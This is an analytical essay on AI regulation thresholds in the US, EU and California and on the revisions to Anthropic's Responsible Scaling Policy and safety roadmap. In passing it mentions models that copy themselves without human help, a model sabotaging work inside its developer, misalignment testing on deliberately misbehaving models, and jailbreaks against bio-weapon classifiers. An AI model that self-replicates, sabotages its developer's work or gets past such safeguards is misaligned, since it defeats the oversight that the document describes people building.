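### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the total is

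$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}.$$

*GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, cites the same figure from Austria's regulator. The model is therefore above the EU threshold and below the American one.

Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, which makes compute a rough guide to capability. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists SB 53's criteria for a definition. Ideally, developers could tell before training whether it covers them, the test would be simple, and outsiders could check the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because developers of proprietary models rarely publish their compute figures and outsiders have to estimate them.

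A fixed compute threshold can miss a dangerous model because it doesn't account for improvements in training methods. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that training efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take only about 2 × 10²⁵ in December 2026, well below a threshold of 10²⁶. A low threshold can also include harmless models, as developers spend more on training and fairly ordinary models cross it.

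The American order also set a lower threshold of 10²³, a thousandth of its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. All three laws count only the computation used in training, so they do not account for what a model gains from using more computation on each answer.

| | US executive order | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placeholder | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties |
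| Who can change it | The commerce secretary, or the president | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | The state Legislature |
| Review date for the threshold | None | None | 1 January each year from 2027 |
| If nobody acts | The number stays | The number stays | The number stays |

### The American threshold disappears with its order

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government on their most powerful models. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), also required the commerce secretary to define which models and computing clusters the duty would cover, and to update the definition regularly. "Until such technical conditions are defined", the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order set a second placeholder for clusters, a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size,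 running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

The order gave no date for the permanent definition, and the Commerce Department never adopted one. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule that kept the 10²⁶ threshold for models, but the rule wasn't final when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The default threshold had applied without any action by the department, but a new president could end the whole arrangement by rescinding the order.

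The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a later order that does not use compute to define the models it covers. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, gave agencies until 1 August to define a "covered frontier model" through classified tests of models' capabilities in cyber operations. Companies that take part would give the government 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners.

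Lawmakers want to know what a model can do, and testing it measures that more directly than counting operations. But a model has to exist before it can be tested, while a developer can estimate compute in advance. If the benchmark is secret, outsiders also can't check which models should have qualified. Taking part is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the definition can decline.

### The Commission's unused power to change the number

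In the EU, the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must also assess risks, test the model for dangerous capabilities, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. A model above this threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities are equivalent. This partly makes up for the weakness of compute as a measure of capability, although someone has to notice the model first.

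Under Article 51, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold as technology changes. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission makes under a power given to it by the Parliament and the Council. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's July amending law, sets out the procedure. The Commission adopts the act and notifies both institutions, which have three months to object. Either can extend that period by three months. The new threshold takes effect if neither objects in that time, or earlier if both say they won't object.

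The Commission's power to change the threshold has a review date, though the threshold itself does not. The power runs for five years from August 2024, and the Commission must report on it at least nine months before the period ends. It renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also revoke it at any time.

According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, the Commission planned to brief member states that September on updating the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption.

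The following April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to one, though tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. The July amending law did not change Article 51, and the threshold was still 10²⁵ in September 2026.

The Commission may have good reasons to wait. Its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026, and companies preparing for enforcement benefit from a stable threshold. Raising it would also release some models from oversight, and by the efficiency argument, a model trained with less compute may be more dangerous now than it would have been in 2023. But the delay shows that the authority to change a placeholder quickly is not enough to get it changed. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and several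 governments want an update, but no deadline requires it to decide either way.

### California's yearly assessment

Unlike the other two laws, SB 53 sets a review date. By 1 January 2027, and each year after, California's Department of Technology must assess recent developments and recommend whether to change three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first two depend on the compute threshold, and the third adds the revenue test.

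The definitions determine how much a company has to publish. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a developer above the compute threshold must publish a brief transparency report. If it also meets the revenue test, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

The department must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, and it accepted public comments until June 2026. It must also consider thresholds used elsewhere and align with any definition in federal law or regulation, to the extent that doing so serves the purposes of SB 53. A federal definition based on secret tests would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that the department prefer tests outsiders can verify.

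The department can recommend a change but can't make one. *California's SB 53*, by the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that earlier drafts would have let the state's Attorney General rewrite the definitions by regulation, but the final version left this to the Legislature. The yearly assessment is therefore a reporting duty. If the department files late or the Legislature ignores its report, the definitions stay as they are. In August 2026, the National Law Review still gave them as 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a register of reports owed to the Legislature, listed no filing. As of December 2026, the report isn't late, since its deadline is still a few weeks away.

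There is a case for leaving the decision to elected legislators, because changing the threshold changes which companies have legal duties. But each update then needs a new bill. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 40 per cent between one yearly assessment and the next. The Reason Foundation doubts that the department can persuade legislators to keep up. A yearly public report at least makes it harder for legislators to claim they were not warned.

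### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The AI Act's high-risk systems are either stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, including hiring, education, policing and border control, or AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 and now start 16 months later, on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products were due to start on 2 August 2027 and now start a year later, on 2 August 2028.

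The Act states these duties in general terms. A developer has to manage risks, use suitable training data, and make its system accurate and robust. Technical standards are supposed to turn these duties into specific tests and procedures. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard, regulators presume that a developer following it complies with the matching part of the law. Without a standard, a developer has to decide for itself what counts as accurate enough, and may have to redo the work when one is published.

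Besides the late standards, the European Union's recitals, the part of a law that gives its reasons, mention delays in appointing national authorities and in preparing the common specifications and guidance that could have substituted for standards. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on high-risk systems, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*. Draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk appeared around the time the postponement became law (Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*).

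In November 2025 the Commission had proposed that the start of the duties depend on when this material was ready. Once it confirmed that enough support was available, the duties would have begun six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for products. The proposal also set latest start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products, which would have applied even without that confirmation.

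The Parliament and the Council dropped the link to readiness and fixed the start dates at the latest ones proposed. Under the Commission's proposal, duties for stand-alone systems would have begun on 1 July 2027 if the Commission had confirmed on 1 January that everything was ready. They now begin five months later, even if the standards arrive early.

Talks on the extension failed in late April 2026, but negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after a nine-hour session (AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*). The original deadline had forced them to act, and they used the time before it to agree on an extension, like Congress facing the end of a continuing resolution.

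### Fixed dates or a start linked to standards

With a fixed date, companies know when they must be ready. Under the linked design, a company selling hiring software might have learned its deadline only six months ahead, and could have argued with the Commission about whether the available standards were adequate. Employees of regulated companies also help write the standards, so the linked design would have given their employers a reason to let the work drag on.

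A fixed date can arrive before the standards are ready, as was about to happen in August 2026. The amending law sets deadlines for some of the missing material, such as guidance on combining the Act with product safety law (1 August 2027) and on monitoring systems after sale (2 September 2027), but not for the standards themselves. A recital says only that the Commission should have support in place "in due time". If the standards are late again, the duties will start anyway unless the Parliament and the Council pass another postponement.

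Companies know this, and some may put off preparing in the hope of a second delay, like the company in Kysar's example that delays complying with a rule it expects to lapse. If enough companies wait, lawmakers will again hear that industry isn't ready.

Supporters of the postponement say that enforcing duties without standards would have cost companies a lot and produced inconsistent decisions across member states. The recitals also describe the cost of keeping the original date as too high. European banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), although their duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot still began in August.

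Critics object to the delay for opposing reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only gained time. Data protection authorities and civil society groups object that people will go without protections for longer (FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's August 2026 Compliance Split*).

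The second objection is stronger than the length of the delay suggests, because the high-risk duties generally don't apply to a system sold before they take effect unless its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, selling a single unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, but other systems have no such deadline. As a result, stand-alone systems first sold during the 16-month postponement may never have to comply.

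How much the exemption matters depends on how often developers redesign their products. Modern AI systems change often, and many of the changes will probably be significant enough to end it. To keep a system exempt, a company could also avoid improving it, which would be bad for the people the system assesses.

A postponement is easier to defend if its cause will be gone by the new date. Here the cause is unfinished work that standards bodies and officials know how to do. Lawmakers could have required a public progress report on the standards well before December 2027, early enough for the Commission to write common specifications if necessary. Because they did not, they may have to make the next decision as close to the deadline as they made this one.

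### Reviews of the Act and its code of practice

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to review the Act on a schedule. Each year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028 it must report on whether the Act needs new categories of high-risk use or better supervision, and by 2 August 2029 it must report on the Act as a whole. It must then repeat both reports every four years. The Act stays in force whether or not the Commission delivers them, and most changes would need a new law from the Parliament and the Council.

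The first major changes to the Act came in 2026, before either report was due. One of them, which applies from 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The recital introducing this ban gives the spread of such systems as the reason. It mentions the yearly review of banned practices but cites no review report. An approaching start date and pressure to simplify EU regulation seem to have done more to get the Act amended than its review clauses did.

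The amending law postponed the high-risk duties but not the reviews. When its report is due in August 2028, the Commission will have eight months of experience with the duties for stand-alone systems, instead of two years under the original schedule. It will have no experience with the duties for products, which begin that same day.

Developers of general-purpose models can also follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that the Commission has confirmed the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and that Anthropic has signed it. The Commission made that judgement soon after publication, when developers had barely begun to apply the code, so it could assess little more than the text.

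Article 56 now requires the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member state representatives, to "regularly monitor and evaluate" whether the code achieves its objectives. The Commission must publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is supposed to encourage revisions as standards emerge. None of these duties has a date, so it is hard to tell when a review is overdue. The existing code remains available in the meantime.

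The July law also removed the Commission's power to formally approve such a code and give it general validity across the EU. Companies can sign the code or show compliance in another way. Those that sign agree to have a safety framework, but they define many of its capability thresholds themselves.

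## Anthropic's scaling policy from promised definitions to dated goals

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has set capability thresholds for itself since September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy covered models that nobody had built yet, so Anthropic promised to supply some definitions later, before it needed them. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It now publishes safety goals with target dates.

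Anthropic decides whether it has kept these promises, and it can change them with its board's approval. But it keeps a log of changes and an archive of old goals, so outsiders can see what it promised and when it changed those promises.

### Levels, tests and a pledge to pause

The 2023 policy sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at the time in ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It called for stronger protection against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next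 level.

Anthropic didn't yet know what future models would be able to do or which safeguards would be enough. It also didn't know how to test for ASL-4, so it promised to define the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained ASL-3 models. It tied the deadline to that training instead of a date because nobody knew when an ASL-3 model would arrive. If Anthropic kept the promise, it would always know how to recognise the next level before training models at the level below.

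In the meantime, Anthropic specified a set of placeholder tasks to check whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Another placeholder was a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that it chose this threshold to "establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats".

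Anthropic had to run its evaluations every three months and whenever a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. Each test had to leave enough of a buffer that a pass would also cover a model with six times the effective compute. Testing again at four times the effective compute therefore left some room for error, provided Anthropic could predict what larger models would do.

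### Three days late

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 in October 2024, it reviewed how well it had followed the first version. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls. It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It replaced the placeholder tasks with others it thought better, although on one reading it should have amended the policy first. Some tests left out standard ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't support such a precise prediction.

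Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls had posed minimal risk. It responded to the missing test techniques by tracking them systematically, and addressed the other three shortfalls by changing the policy. The new policy set the interval at six months, clarified the ambiguity about tasks, and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates.

A three-day delay is a poor reason to extend a deadline by three months, but Anthropic had a better one. It had found that the short interval made teams run frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. Suppose a dangerous capability appears at a random moment, tests take place every *T* months, and each test has a chance *p* of detecting it. The average delay before detection is

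$$T\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{2}\right).$$

Thorough tests run every six months, each with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a capability, find it an average of 3.7 months after it emerges. Hurried tests every three months do equally well if each has a 58 per cent chance of detecting it. On these assumptions, the longer interval is safer only if hurrying reduces a test's chance of detecting the capability by more than about a third. Anthropic gave no estimate of this reduction when it explained the change in interval. It kept the fourfold rule, which limits how much a model can grow between tests.

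Version 2.0 also replaced the placeholder threshold for self-copying with a checkpoint that would prompt further testing, because Anthropic had since concluded that the capability didn't by itself call for ASL-3 safeguards. The company added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance. Staff would instead make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Both points are reasonable, but without a preset pass mark, outsiders have less to judge a result against.

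### The promise to define ASL-4

Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March 2025. According to the full changelog, Anthropic would no longer promise to define the evaluations for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. The company said dangerous capabilities don't naturally fall into levels, so grouping them that way added needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The shorter summary on the updates page includes the new commitment but not the one it replaced.

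In 2025, the newsletter Obsolete accused Anthropic of breaking its ASL-4 promise. Anthropic replied that it had defined the capability thresholds, and one critic retracted their criticism.

The reply covers only part of the promise, because a developer can define a threshold without knowing how to evaluate a model against it. A threshold might be the ability to do all the work of a junior AI researcher. An evaluation would set specific research tasks and state how many a model must complete before Anthropic treats it as having that ability. However, Anthropic had already given up fixed tests in version 2.0, so by 2025 a promise to define the tests for the next level no longer fitted the rest of the policy.

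Later events suggest that measurement was the harder part. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it didn't have to rely only on its judgement about the threshold.

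Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, raised the same problem with biological weapons. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the evaluations in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post on the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks). Plans that expert teams wrote with the model's help got no more than 3 out of 10 from graders for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that these scores didn't call for the next set of safeguards, but asked what score would have, a question that a definition written in advance would have answered.

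### A narrower standard, days before it applied

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which specifies the attackers who must not be able to steal a model. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable staff working under the influence of a foreign government. Version 2.2 of the policy extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, a change Anthropic called a minor revision to a footnote.

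It argued that the standard existed mainly to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons. A universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards on almost any subject, was more likely to allow this than theft, and few employees could steal a model anyway. The standard also addressed the danger of a model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

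Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a provisional step before it had established that the model needed them. This is a sensible default when underestimating the danger could do far more harm than unnecessary protection.

The change to the standard may have been right on its merits, but its timing makes it hard to trust. A company that will soon have to meet a requirement has an obvious reason to relax it, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the earlier version. The current policy allows Anthropic to publish a change on the day it takes effect. A 60-day notice period would help because employees and outside researchers could object while the old standard still applied.

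### Why the pledge to pause went

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 the following February, saying it had spent more than two years learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The new version had no such unconditional commitment.

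Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly argued that stopping would help nobody if competitors kept going. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company after it made the original commitments, went further. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes him as an advocate of the change who thinks the strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

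Suppose that over some period Anthropic adds 1 chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe and two rivals add 3 each, for a total of about 7. If Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 6. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the rivals' combined risk from 6 to more than 7, for instance because they lose access to Anthropic's safety research or face less pressure to copy its safeguards. The pause could also lower the rivals' risk, if they are hurrying partly because they compete with Anthropic. So the argument that a pause would make the world less safe depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier. Nobody has measured this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in estimating it generously.

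A rigid pledge also puts pressure on a company's staff to find that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, because crossing it could oblige the company to stop work worth billions of dollars. Softer consequences may produce more honest assessments, but those assessments are less useful because the company can report a serious risk and continue the work.

Zvi objects that people had relied on the old policy. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the pledge in practice. He still thinks the company broke important promises, and that companies and governments will find it harder to trust Anthropic, or each other, as a result. He argues that abandoning a promise does harm even if making it was a mistake. Some critics concluded that no safety commitment by an AI company is worth anything.

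Anthropic did keep some expensive commitments, including ASL-3 protections, so that conclusion goes too far. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Zvi reports that Anthropic itself judged the policy's results to be mixed. The policy had led to better safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks of their own. But it hadn't produced agreement on how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and governments had acted slowly. If the pledge was meant to hold until governments took over, it ended before they had done so.

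### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Version 3.0 retained a conditional promise to delay in two situations. One is when Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If necessary, it must delay until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

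The other situation arises when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

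That leaves the case in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic gave this case as its reason for dropping the pledge, and it may well be the most common one. The promises also apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence, so by default it is free to proceed when the evidence is uncertain. The old pledge instead barred Anthropic from going on to the next level until it had adequate safeguards.

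Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may still pause for other reasons. The company postponed a training run in November 2026, which its chief executive called a proactive step, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that once AI can automate research, developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes ambitious security projects and intensive monitoring of its internal work, but no guarantee that it will meet the recommended standard. In a second post under the same title, Zvi calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also cites the forecaster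 Peter Wildeford, who thinks voluntary self-governance will largely have failed if Anthropic, at least while it is ahead, doesn't meet the standards it wants for everyone.

### Risk Reports every three to six months

The strongest scheduled commitment in the new policy is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It describes the threats they pose, the safeguards in place, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also discuss any changes to the company's safety goals and any goals the company missed. The report's cut-off date can be no more than 30 days before publication.

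If Anthropic judges that an internal model developed between reports poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment (harmful behaviour that the developer didn't intend), it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days. The policy therefore combines scheduled reports with a trigger for earlier analysis if capability jumps suddenly.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 of the policy in late February 2026. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is dated August, about six months later and at the very end of the permitted interval. It may have been a few days early or late, depending on the day in August. The third is due by February 2027. At this pace Anthropic will produce two reports a year, the fewest the policy allows.

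The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to carry out the policy, approve each report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks other companies create anyway, it also needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public purpose.

Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures. It can confirm that a report was published, but it doesn't judge whether the report was right. The August report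 includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment, which may catch errors but can hardly count as independent.

Anthropic has revised the rewritten policy four times:

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | AI Safety Levels and the pledge to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Six-month testing interval; no fixed tests; a threshold for AI research |
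| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; two AI research thresholds; no promise to define the next level's tests |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Risk Reports and dated goals; no unilateral pledge to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Trust to request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
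| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Another revision of the AI research threshold; disclosure of redactions; a smaller guaranteed readership for unredacted reports |

Version 3.4 appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. It guarantees that at least 200 employees will see a fully unredacted Risk Report, whereas earlier versions promised this to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic attributed the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. The change matters because the policy relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much.

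### The roadmap and its record

The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic says it will openly grade its progress against these goals, which "are not hard commitments". It hopes publishing them will act as a "forcing function", making departments work together on projects they might otherwise put off. It promises to try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because the company can't meet it.

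Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording of each goal, and the current goals are in the roadmap that Anthropic (2026) last revised in October. Together they give this record:

| Goal | First target date | Changes | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Two under way by 2 April |
| Plan and cost a prototype of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
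| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a particular model | 30 September 2026 | New name | Achieved |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished on 29 March; closed in May without a successor |
| Publish a policy roadmap for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Looser deadline for publishing updates | Retired on 19 October, partly met |
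| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | None | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Monitor all critical internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Make a long list of general security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Data centres and platform security added | Open |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | New in October | Open |
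| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | New in October | Open |

The goal with the clearest result was internal red-teaming, or attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders for jailbreaks that get past the classifiers it uses to block help with biological weapons, and it aimed to build an internal method that would do at least as well as all of them combined. It then compared an automated system with outside submissions on eight questions, against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the outside contests had run for weeks or months.

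Anthropic stated the test in advance and met the goal almost three months early. The goal left Anthropic to judge whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and it hasn't yet published the detailed account it plans to write. Still, 24 comparisons with no losses are strong evidence that Anthropic met a goal it had only moderate confidence of reaching.

Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed the secure research environment by four and a half months. It thought the staff would do more good working on general security improvements, and it had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By the new date it had built prototypes and listed the controls it needed, but had not focused on matching physical security, "in favor of other work". The explanation is plausible, but it also shows how easily a company can satisfy its rule against weakening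 goals it can't carry out. The staff needed to meet a goal almost always have other work they could do, so when a company misses one, it is rarely clear whether it couldn't meet the goal or chose not to.

The data retention goal concerned customers whose data Anthropic doesn't keep, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic promised an internal report and, within six weeks of it, either a new goal or an announcement that there wouldn't be one. The report was on time, and in May Anthropic announced there would be no new goal. It said that it was working on a major data project and that its internal processes would keep the work moving. That may be true, but the reason for a public goal was that internal processes might not be enough. Anthropic can likewise meet the January deadline for its proposal on the pace of AI development by explaining why it decided not to publish one.

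Claude's Constitution is a public document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic originally promised to publish changes to it within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July 2026 it moved the start of the 90-day period to the deployment of a model trained on the new text, and described this as a clarification. If Anthropic revised the text on 1 March and deployed the model on 1 August, the change would move the publication deadline from 30 May to 30 October.

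The same goal included checking a representative sample of training data for conflicts with the Constitution. Anthropic ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. A later run also found nothing. Dropping the check was a good result of the review if the check was useless, but it may have found nothing because it was insensitive. Anthropic could have tested this by planting conflicting examples in the data, much as it tests its alignment assessments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. It admitted that it had done less of that testing of its assessments than it intended. Anthropic retired the whole goal 18 days after the target date. It promised to think about which alignment goals would work best but set no date for adopting new ones.

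### Anthropic as its own examiner

Anthropic writes the roadmap goals, can change them, and decides whether it has met them. The archive makes it harder for Anthropic to overstate its results, because anyone can compare a goal's original wording with the result. Readers can see, for instance, that Anthropic called a project "broadly achieved" even though it lacked the physical security it was supposed to include. They can't check much of the underlying work, such as the unpublished report on data retention. If Anthropic misses a date, it only has to report and discuss the failure.

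The stakes are higher for the AI research threshold, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, split in two in 2025, and reworded three times in 2026. In July 2026, Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because of AI's own contribution to research. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

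METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic's progress with unusually deep access. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that converts directly to Anthropic's scale, the annual gain could be anywhere from about 17 to 729 times, which is too wide a range to show whether the company has passed the threshold of 81. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

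In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model didn't meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zvi objected that METR's estimate made that conclusion hard to justify. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish report relaying the Financial Times, says that Anthropic activated part of its policy just before the listing.

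The filing may be a more reliable self-assessment than the roadmap, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus. But investors care about different things from people worried about catastrophes, and a company that tells them its research is accelerating may be trying to attract investment as well as warn of risk.

Anthropic's determination also came before some of the protections planned for that stage. In February the company thought AI might automate or dramatically accelerate research as soon as early 2027, and expected to have achieved most of its roadmap goals by then. When it announced in November that it had met the threshold, it had finished the red-teaming and the early security projects, but its goals for monitoring internal AI development and automating attack investigations weren't due until January. The roadmap has only dates, with no trigger that would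 have made those deadlines earlier when Anthropic concluded that progress was faster than expected.

The determination also doesn't automatically require an outside review. The policy requires one when a particular model crosses the threshold and the public report omits important information, but Anthropic based its determination on future models. If the Risk Report due by February covers one of those models, Anthropic will have to decide whether that model is highly capable and whether the public version omits enough to require the review.

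## OpenAI's compute pledge and the training pauses of 2026

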